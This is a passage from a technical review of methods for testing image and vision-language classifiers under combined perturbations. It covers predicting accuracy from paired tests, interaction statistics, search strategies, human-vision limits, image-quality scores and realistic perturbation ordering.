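A tester with twelve perturbations can measure every pair within a day, but not every longer combination. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, try to predict the longer ones. Their tool runs all tests with one or two perturbations, then estimates a classifier's accuracy under three or four. (Arif and Hartung also worked on TESTNAV, the comparison of random and genetic search.)

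Each perturbation has six levels, from 0 (off) to 5. For three perturbations, the number of tests is:

| Perturbations switched on | Tests without order | Tests with order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 | 15 |
| Two | 75 | 150 |
| Three | 125 | 750 |
| Total | 216 | 916 |

The experiments use the 216 tests that ignore order. The predictor receives only the levels, so it gives noise followed by blur the same score as blur followed by noise. To cover order, a tester would need a predictor that takes order as input and would have to run 166 tests to predict the other 750.

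### Multiplying accuracies

If perturbations act independently, a model's accuracy under a combination of them is the product of its accuracies under each one. In an example from Arif and colleagues, a model's accuracy is 0.9 under one perturbation, 0.8 under a second and 0.7 under a third. Its predicted accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

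A measured accuracy far from the product suggests an interaction. To rule out chance, Arif and colleagues propose a χ² test. If r is the predicted accuracy, r̂ the measured one and N the number of images, each combination contributes

(r̂ − r)² / [r(1 − r)/N]

With 1,000 images and a prediction of 0.72, a measured accuracy of 0.70 contributes 2, which could easily be chance, while 0.60 contributes 71, which is too large to be chance. The tester then adds up the contributions. If only chance separates the measurements from the predictions, the sum for 75 independent pairs should be around 75, and it exceeds 96 only about 5% of the time.

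Another possible cause of a departure from the product is that the product counts the model's errors on the original images more than once. The driving model in the experiments scores 0.822 on unaltered images. Two perturbations that have no effect would each leave it at 0.822, but the product would predict 0.676 for the pair. Dividing each accuracy by the original accuracy before multiplying avoids this problem.

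Another cause is that some images are harder than others. If the model fails on the same 10% of images under blur and under zoom, and is correct on the rest even when both are applied, its accuracy on the pair is 0.90. Multiplying the two separate accuracies predicts 0.81, although neither perturbation makes the other worse.

Arif and colleagues also expect three perturbations to be independent, under realistic conditions, if every pair of them is. This made-up example shows how that can fail:

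| Quarter of the images | Blur alone | Zoom alone | Contrast alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | right | wrong |
| Second | right | wrong | right |
| Third | wrong | right | right |
| Fourth | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Suppose the model classifies an image correctly under a combination of perturbations only if it does so under each one alone. Three perturbations could then each give an accuracy of 0.5, and each pair 0.25, as independence predicts. But all three together would give 0 instead of 0.125 if the model classified no image correctly under every one of them.

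Arif and colleagues don't report how many of their combinations pass the χ² test or how accurate the simple product would have been. They use a more flexible predictor in their experiments.

### What a random forest can predict

A decision tree divides the tests with a series of questions, such as whether the blur is above level 2. Its prediction for a new test is the share of correct answers among the training tests in the same group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Arif and colleagues use 100 trees and train the forest on the individual right and wrong answers from all tests with up to two perturbations.

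The trees in a forest usually differ because each trains on a random part of the data. Here, every tree trains on all the data and may use any perturbation at every split, so the 100 trees should be nearly identical. Arif and colleagues also chose these settings by comparing prediction errors on real results with three perturbations. A tester who wants to avoid running such tests would not have those results.

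A more basic limit is that the forest can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data. The training tests have at most two perturbations switched on, so each tree groups a three-perturbation test with some of those tests, and the forest's prediction is an average of their accuracies. If the most harmful pair leaves an accuracy of 0.40 and all three perturbations together leave 0.25, the forest overestimates the accuracy by at least 0.15. A tester looking for the worst combination needs accurate predictions for the most harmful combinations.

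### Stopping early

The tool also saves time by not running every image through every test:

1. Split the images into batches of 100.
2. Apply the perturbations to one batch and record the share of correct answers.
3. Stop when this share has changed by less than 0.005 from batch to batch over a window of three. Otherwise continue with the next batch.

The share of correct answers in a batch of 100 is always a multiple of 0.01, so the rule as printed stops only after several batches in a row have exactly the same number of correct answers. Two batches agree about 31% of the time if the model's accuracy is 99%, but only 6% of the time if it is 50%. The rule should therefore save the most batches on perturbations that hardly affect the model.

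Leaving out the 125 tests with three perturbations saves 58% of the inferences (runs of the model on one input). Early stopping raises the saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks, but adds nothing on the fifth task, which uses text.

### Accuracy on five tasks

The experiments with three perturbations used the first three in each row below, and those with four used all of them:

| Task | Inputs | Original accuracy | Perturbations |
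|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10,000 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10,000 | 94.7% | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| Objects in street scenes | 1,000 | 82.2% | translation, scale, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | 97.6% | darkening, codec error, Gaussian blur, exposure |
| Pairs of questions | 1,000 | 91.2% | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

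Arif and colleagues ran every combination to check the predictions. They report an aggregate error below 7%, and more than 90% of the errors for single tests are within 0.1 of zero. But the 90% figure covers all 216 tests, including 91 that the forest had trained on. If all the larger errors were in the other 125, up to 17% of the predictions for tests it hadn't seen could be off by more than 0.1.

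Users can also ask for the average accuracy over part of the space, for example all tests with zoom above level 2. The experiments include twelve such queries. The hardest covers the 27 tests with all three perturbations at level 3 or higher. The forest had trained on none of these tests, and its largest error across the five tasks was 0.109. Errors on individual tests may be larger, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average.

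The paper defines error as predicted minus actual accuracy but calls positive errors underestimates, so it is unclear whether the forest's predictions were too high or too low. Too high seems more likely, because accuracy falls further as perturbations are added, and the forest can't predict an accuracy below the lowest among the pairs it was trained on.

The average error over the whole space understates the forest's error on the tests it has to predict. If the forest were off by 0.109 on each of the 125 predicted tests and exact on the other 91, the average error would be only 0.063.

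The choice of training tests is well supported. Arif and colleagues compared training on the tests with the fewest perturbations against training on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole space. The first method had lower errors throughout, even though it had to predict the tests with the most perturbations. With four perturbations, the tool measures 171 tests and predicts the other 1,125, with errors similar to those for three perturbations.

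### Average surprises and the worst case

If these results hold more widely, most long combinations do about as much damage as tests of their pairs would predict. A tester who wants the average accuracy under combined rain, blur and noise could then save a lot of computing by testing pairs instead of the full combination.

They are less reassuring for someone who wants to find the worst case, because a predictor with a tiny average error can still miss the one combination that an optimiser is searching for. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may misestimate accuracy when an effect can't be predicted from single and paired perturbations. They suggest running some tests with three perturbations if a tester suspects such effects, and leave automatic detection to future work.

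Few experiments measure how large these effects are. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, took one photograph of a weld and randomly changed its brightness, rotation and tilt 1,000 times. They then divided the variance of the classifier's output (the log-odds of a class) into shares called Sobol indices, each due to one perturbation or to the interaction of a particular group of them.

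The three perturbations on their own account for 65% of the variance, the three pairs for 29%, and the interaction of all three for 6%. This supports prediction from pairs, but only for one image. Bahr and colleagues calculated these shares from a fourth-degree polynomial that approximates the classifier. Only 4 of the polynomial's 35 possible terms involve all three perturbations, so it would smooth over a sudden failure that needs all three. A rare failure also adds little to the variance, however severe it is.

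The same study shows that single perturbations are not always enough. For a model that checks brand emblems on BMW cars, the researchers varied the lighting and rotated the emblem by up to 180° in either direction. The interaction of the two accounts for 40% of the variance, more than either does alone.

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on six corruptions one at a time, including blur, noise and a swirl, then tested them on 160 ordered combinations of two to six. They also measured how similarly each network responded to an image under different single corruptions, but this similarity did not correlate with accuracy on the combinations. Similarity is a different predictor from accuracy on pairs, but the result suggests that steady behaviour under single corruptions may be a poor predictor of accuracy on long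 chains.

### Failures that reduced suites leave behind

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many failures a tester misses by running only part of a full set of tests. They tested models that answer questions about images, altering the image and the wording of the question together. They used five kinds of image change (such as blur and JPEG compression) and five kinds of text change (such as typos and random capitals), each at four levels. That gives 40 single tests and 20 × 20 = 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions.

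Each combination has one image change and one text change, so the study shows what tests of single changes miss. It does not test whether results for pairs predict results for triples. The order of the changes also does not matter, because they affect different inputs.

The table starts with the questions that a model answered correctly both unaltered and in all 40 single tests. The last two columns count only those questions that also passed a smaller suite of combinations, and give the share of them that failed at least one of the other combinations:

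| Model | Passed all single tests | Failed at least one of 400 combinations | Failed another after passing the 25 strongest | Failed another after passing 100 equal-level ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 30.0% |

These failures are rare. Qwen2.5-VL failed on only 0.5% of the combinations for its 540 questions, about 1,100 out of 216,000. But the failures are spread over 155 questions, so 28.7% of the questions have at least one combination that makes the model fail, despite the low average error. This share depends on the number of tests, and falls to 16.4% on average with three kinds of change for each input instead of five.

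A model can pass the strongest combinations and fail a milder one. Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so a stronger typo setting may change different letters, and a stronger brightness setting may darken an image that the weaker one lightened. Part of the gap therefore comes from the particular change rather than its strength.

Wan and Wang also checked whether the failures were real. About 90% of the two Qwen models' failures recurred in a second run, while fewer than 1% of matched passes became failures. They then examined 71 failures on questions that had failed only once, where a single grading mistake would matter most, and upheld 57 after resolving disputes over wording and format.

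### Adding margins instead of counting passes

A failure under a combination does not have to involve an interaction. Two changes may each bring the model closer to a mistake, and together push it over the line. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, separate the two cases with the model's margin, the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer it gives under the combination. If the effects add up, then

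predicted margin = image change alone + text change alone − original

Here are two made-up failures:

| | Original | Image change alone | Text change alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Interaction | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The model passes both single tests in each row. In the first row, the two small margins are enough to predict the failure. In the second, the sum predicts a correct answer.

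Duan and colleagues applied this to 84,768 failures in which a model had handled each change alone. The sum predicted 83.5% of them, and the other 16.5% were interactions. Because the researchers looked only at failures, the figures don't show how often the sum would predict a failure that does not occur. They changed the images with a generative model that edits parts of the picture, so the shares could differ for blur and rain.

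Still, recording margins could make predictions from short tests much more accurate. If the tester records only right and wrong, a pass with a margin of 0.1 looks the same as one with a margin of 5. IoU keeps some of this information because it falls gradually.

### Using predictions to guide a search

A search can use a predictor to decide what to test next, then measure the real result. An inaccurate prediction wastes an evaluation, but it can't produce a false counterexample. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) did this for a classifier that recognises dogs. They described each test by five attributes: weather, location, time of day, the dog's colour and the viewpoint. After removing impossible cases such as snow inside a house, they had 1,032 combinations.

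Their search repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the results so far to predict the classifier's accuracy for every untested combination.
2. Choose the combination with the greatest potential to beat the worst one found so far.
3. Generate images of it from a text description, measure the classifier's accuracy on them, and add the result to the data.

The search found all of the worst 10% of combinations after about 300 evaluations, by which point random choice would have found about 29% of them. A genetic algorithm also did much better than random choice, but combinatorial test suites did not. The suite that covers every three-way combination of attribute values contains 61 tests, and the classifier had high accuracy on most of them.

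Le Coz and colleagues also compared several predictors. Lasso did best when there was little training data. It is a linear model that adds up a separate effect for each attribute value and has no interaction terms. This result fits the finding that most damage is additive, but the attributes, such as a dog's colour and location, are not perturbations and are not applied in any order.

In tests of simulated systems, predictors of this kind usually keep learning. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) reviews 14 papers that replace some resource-intensive test runs with predictions. Twelve build the predictor automatically and improve it during the search, and none keeps it fixed. TestifAI's forest, by contrast, doesn't change after the tests of single perturbations and pairs.

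One such method is SAMOTA, by Haq and colleagues, which alternates between two stages, as *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes. The first stage trains predictors on all the tests so far and uses them to search for the most promising new test. The second groups similar candidates and trains a separate predictor for each group, to search that region more closely. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) calls accurate predictors unrealistic for sequences of up to 2,500 actions. A chain of six perturbations is much shorter, so this objection is weaker here.

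A predictor can also learn from other models. Wan and Wang ranked the 400 combinations by how often they had made three other models fail, then tested a new model on different images in that order. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found with 25 combinations per question:

| Model | Random | Pairwise covering array | Strongest first | Order learned from other models |
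|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.2% | 52.7% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43.7% | 57.1% | 67.7% | 80.2% |
| LLaVA | 40.3% | 55.4% | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 45.7% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 65.9% |

The learned order does 11 to 15 points better than testing the strongest combinations first, except on BLIP-2, where the gain could be due to chance. The covering array does worse because it treats the kind and level of each change as four separate factors. For instance, it tests blur with typos at only one pair of levels, but many failures occur only at particular levels.

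The learned order needs few queries only if results from the three other models already exist. Testing a new model on 300 questions takes 10,000 to 13,000 queries, but collecting those earlier results takes another 327,000 to 420,000.

In the railway experiment, Otte and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 30 clusters, and blur appeared early in every chain, so a tester could start each new search from the most damaging chains found in earlier ones.

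The tester could also use part of the 5,000-evaluation budget to test pairs. With twelve perturbations at five strengths, testing the original images, all single perturbations and all pairs in both orders takes 3,361 evaluations. That leaves 1,639 for the longer chains that a predictor ranks as most harmful. Predicting the effect of six perturbations from pairs is a much larger extrapolation than predicting the effect of three or four, so it would make sense to test some chains of three first and use the results to correct the predictor before moving on to six.

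## When a perturbed image is still a fair test

If an optimiser finds a chain that hides the track from a person too, the failure is hardly the model's fault. Volpi and Murino's content-preserving condition, which their search did not enforce, would exclude such chains. It requires an ideal observer O to give every image xᵢ the same label before and after a chain T:

O(T(xᵢ)) = O(xᵢ) for all i

Strictly speaking, a chain breaks this condition if it makes even one of 300 images unreadable. A tester may prefer to keep the chain and leave that image out of the score. For models that output masks, the condition also needs a tolerance, because even careful people rarely draw the same mask twice. For example, the tester could require an IoU of at least 0.9 between the masks the observer draws before and after the chain is applied.

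The condition covers only whether the image is readable. An image can be perfectly readable and still never occur in use:

| | Could occur in use | Could not occur in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Light rain at dusk. A failure counts against the model. | A purple sky. A failure may point to a real weakness. |
| **Unreadable** | Fog that hides the rails. The train's other systems have to cope. | Contrast set to zero. The test is worthless. |

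### Why separate limits are not enough

The usual safeguard is a limit on each perturbation, such as the 1% rule in the railway experiment. But perturbations that are harmless one at a time can make an image unreadable together. Suppose a rail one pixel wide is 60 grey levels brighter than the gravel, and the sensor then adds noise with a standard deviation of 10:

| Applied before the noise | Rail minus gravel | Multiple of the noise |
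|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 6 |
| Fog that keeps 60% of the contrast | 36 | 3.6 |
| Contrast reduced to 60% | 36 | 3.6 |
| 3×3 mean blur | 20 | 2 |
| All three | 7.2 | 0.72 |

Each perturbation alone leaves the rail at least twice as strong as the noise, but all three together leave it weaker than the noise. A person may still be able to follow a long rail, because the eye connects many faint pixels, but a small object would disappear.

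Stricter limits on each perturbation would solve this, but they would rule out even a small 3×3 blur. To keep the rail at twice the noise under all three perturbations, each could remove at most 31% of the contrast, and that blur removes 67%. It makes more sense to judge the finished image.

### Limits from human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive limits from experiments with about 2,000 people. They first needed a measure of change that works across images, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides it. Their measure starts from visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing quality score that is 1 if an altered image is as good as the original:

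visual change = 1 − VIF

They set the visual change to zero if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the image.

Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight transformations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then looked for the amount of visual change at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. They also looked for the amount at which people's answers stopped matching those for the originals:

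| Transformation | Limit for accuracy, ImageNet | Limit for matching answers, ImageNet | Limit for accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Shift of colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
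| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

By this measure, people could still recognise cars in blurred ImageNet pictures when almost none of the original quality remained. Judged by what people can recognise, ImageNet-C's five severity levels stop too early for noise, defocus blur and frost, and go too far for brightness.

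The limits apply only to the task and kind of image they were measured on. Within ImageNet they are stable, since random subsets of the results gave similar curves, but the limits for the tiny CIFAR-10 images are mostly much lower. Tracing a rail to the pixel is also harder than noticing a car, so a railway tester would need a new experiment. It wouldn't have to be large, because the 5,000 answers for one transformation took less than 17 minutes of viewing time in total.

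Hu and colleagues then required that a model lose no accuracy within the human limits. None of 13 image classifiers met their requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not always mean a large loss. Under noise, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. The check also adds a safety margin for sampling error, about one percentage point in this case, so ResNet50 would have needed 100.5% on the noisy images to pass. Some of the CIFAR-10 models did worse, with losses of 0.8 to 8 points under contrast changes.

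All these limits apply to single transformations, and it is unclear how to extend them to chains. For a chain of defocus blur and colour jitter, the tester could choose 0.98, 0.48 or something in between as the limit. VIF also suits only changes that resemble a local loss of signal plus added noise, which excludes the warp and zoom in the railway chains. The safest way to set a limit for chains is to show people images altered by chains.

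### People inside the search

Some optimisers only need to know which candidates are best, and a person can supply that. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used one called CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters and moves the distribution towards the best ones. Their search alters one image at a time:

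1. Draw several altered versions of the image.
2. Run the classifier, and black out every version that it still puts in the same class as the original.
3. Ask a person to pick the remaining versions that look closest to the original.
4. Move the distribution towards those versions and repeat.

When the search could only darken the red, green and blue channels, three rounds were enough, with 20 versions per round and five picks. For changes to individual pixels, the person had to make 100 or 180 choices, each among four versions.

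The method assumes that people agree on what looks similar. To test this, Salamati and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the five versions closest to each of ten images. Their figures imply that two people differed in about 0.8 of their five picks on average, while a ranking by total pixel difference differed from a person's picks in 1.2. The agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because participants saw only versions that fooled the classifier, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Two people picking at random would differ in 3.75 picks on average if there were 20 versions, but in only 0.83 if there were six.

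Some searches look for the smallest visible change to one image, whereas a search for chains looks for the chain that does the most damage to hundreds of images. No one can inspect 5,000 chains on 300 images each, but a person could look at a sample of images whenever a chain is about to become the new worst case, and reject the chain if the images are unreadable. In a random search with 5,000 draws, a new worst case turns up about nine times on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/5,000). The number would be higher for an optimiser that improves in small steps, or if the person rejected many chains.

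### Image-quality scores

Software can check every candidate, though less reliably. Arif and colleagues use Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares a whole set of altered images with the originals. Inception, an existing image classifier, turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. For two such lists a and b, the similarity is k(a, b) = (a·b/2048 + 1)³, and

KID = average k among the originals + average k among the altered images − 2 × average k between the two sets

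If the altered images resemble the originals as closely as the originals resemble each other, KID is near zero.

In one example, two perturbed versions of the same image each had severity levels that added up to 10. The first had four perturbations, at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, and a KID of 0.043, and Arif and colleagues considered it probably valid. The second had three perturbations and a KID of 0.088, and they considered it probably invalid. On that dataset, images with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid, and some images whose levels added up to 14 still scored that low. Capping the total severity would therefore exclude some fair tests and admit some unfair ones.

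On another dataset, KID itself failed to separate identifiable images from unidentifiable ones. Images with equal scores could be either, and some with higher scores were easier to identify than others with lower scores. One likely reason is that KID describes a set of images, while identifiability is a property of each image. A chain that blacks out a few images and hardly changes the rest might score the same as one that slightly blurs them all.

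Arif and colleagues also predict these quality scores for longer combinations from tests of one and two perturbations, as they do for accuracy. On two of their five tasks, the average error was about 0.1. If the limit for those tasks is near 0.06, we can't tell from such a prediction whether an image is above or below it.

Other scores have the same basic problem. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of degradations with three common quality metrics. They say explicitly that the results describe distortion strength and don't measure how hard the task becomes.

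An imperfect image-quality score is riskier to rely on when a search is looking for the worst case. Suppose a tester permits every chain with a KID of up to 0.06, and 2% of the permitted chains make the images unreadable. If the search tries 5,000 permitted chains, about 100 will make the images unreadable. The model fails badly on those images, so the search is likely to return one of these chains as its worst case. A person should therefore look at the final images even if every candidate passed a quality check.

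### The order in which a camera works

An image can be readable even if no camera could have recorded it. Becker and colleagues sort degradations by the stage at which they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, processing and compression, or data transfer. They don't model combinations, but their stages suggest that a realistic chain should apply perturbations in the order they would arise. Light passes through the weather before it reaches the lens and sensor, and software processes the image after that.

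The chain that Otte and colleagues found for snow with a wiper breaks this rule because it draws the rain after the blur, noise, warp and zoom. In a real photograph, an out-of-focus lens would blur the raindrops along with the rails, the sensor would add grain to both, and a digital zoom would enlarge both.

The rule excludes most chains, so the search has far fewer to consider. If a chain has two perturbations from each of three stages, only the order within each pair is free, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 720 possible orders. If a tester has twelve perturbations, four from each stage, 13,248 of the 665,280 chains of six follow the rule, or about one in 50. The search can enforce the rule with only a small change to how it uses sorting keys. It sorts the six chosen perturbations by stage first, then uses their keys only to order those from the same stage.

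Some perturbations, however, are hard to assign to a single stage of producing an image. Becker and colleagues point out that blur can come from poor focus, movement during the exposure or, later, smoothing software, so the tester has to decide which one the blur is meant to imitate. A warp might likewise stand for a tilted camera or a correction in software. Stages also repeat in some uses, such as when people crop, recolour and compress pictures several times before posting them online. A camera on a train, by contrast, has a fixed sequence of steps.

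Perturbations applied in the right order can still be inaccurate simulations. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that handles a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail on real motion blur or defocus. The perturbations may also not belong together. Hu and colleagues compared 50 transformations from two software libraries with a checklist of known hazards for computer vision, and 45 matched a hazard. A match can justify including snow in a search, but the search could still add snow to a field of summer flowers.

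### Can an impossible image reveal a real weakness?

Some testers may reply that realism is unnecessary, because a model that fails on an impossible image may have a weakness that also matters on real ones. Volpi and Murino's digit models offer some support for this. Their search could turn digits into negatives or tint them heavily, which few cameras would do, yet training on the chains it found helped the models read photographs of house numbers. Real house numbers come in many colours, so at least some of the weaknesses it found also affected real images.

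These gains come from training on about a hundred chains, so they can't show whether any single chain reveals a real weakness. A tester can check one chain by reordering its perturbations. The snow-and-wiper chain has one weather effect (rain), two lens and sensor effects (blur and noise), and three changes we can count as processing (warp, zoom and padding). Keeping these groups in sequence leaves 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 realistic orders, and scoring all of them on the cluster's 97 images takes about a minute.

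The original chain lowered the mean IoU by 0.44. If one of the realistic orders lowered it by 0.40, the impossible order would hardly matter, and the tester would have a fairer counterexample. If the most harmful realistic order lowered it by only 0.10, most of the damage would depend on the impossible order, at least at these strengths. A new search limited to realistic orders, which would take just under seven hours for this cluster, might still find a more harmful chain.

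How much it matters that a perturbed image is realistic depends on the purpose of the test. A developer trying to improve a model can learn from its failure on an image with a purple sky, but someone deciding whether a train may run without a driver needs to know about failures under conditions the train could meet.

### Random chains and typical performance

A search for the worst chain doesn't show how a model usually performs. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, measure something closer to that for detectors of AI-generated images. Each test image receives its own random chain from a collection of 35 transformations in eleven groups, such as blur, noise, compression and geometric changes:

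1. Draw between one and five groups, without repeats.
2. Pick one transformation from each group.
3. Draw a strength for each from five levels, with the middle levels most likely.
4. Apply the transformations in random order and record the exact chain.

The lowest level is barely visible, and the highest is severe but meant to leave the image recognisable. Each transformation is calibrated separately, so five strong ones together may still ruin an image. Such chains are rare because most strengths are moderate, but an optimiser would select them. Random order is also more reasonable here than on a train, because pictures online have varied histories.

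Gushchin and colleagues score a detector by the chance that it rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hardest images after processing, the best conventional detector scored 0.550 with its original training, and the best one trained on REALIS scored 0.752. The detector DMID did better than another, UFD, on clean images, but after processing UFD scored about 0.76 and DMID 0.63, with every image generator given equal weight. Testing only clean images would therefore have favoured the wrong detector for use online.

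If 50 of 1,000 independent random chains cause a failure, the estimated failure rate is 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. This rate depends on the chosen mixture of chains. Gushchin and colleagues chose their mixture to imitate realistic processing. To estimate the rate for a railway, the tester would need to know how often rain, fog and darkness occur together on the line.

The measurement would take about seven minutes at the speed that Otte and colleagues report, because each of the 8,500 railway photographs would get its own random chain and go through the model once.

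Gushchin and colleagues also used the recorded chains to examine the failures more closely and found, for example, that repeated compression did damage even at its lowest setting. They caution that their comparisons describe whole chains and don't isolate the effect of each step, because several transformations act on the same image.

Applying perturbations in random order makes it easier to measure the effect of their order. About half of the images that received both blur and compression, chosen at random, were blurred first. The difference in error rates between the two halves therefore estimates how much the order of these two perturbations matters on average. Chains from an optimiser's search don't allow this comparison, because the optimiser chose their order in response to the scores.
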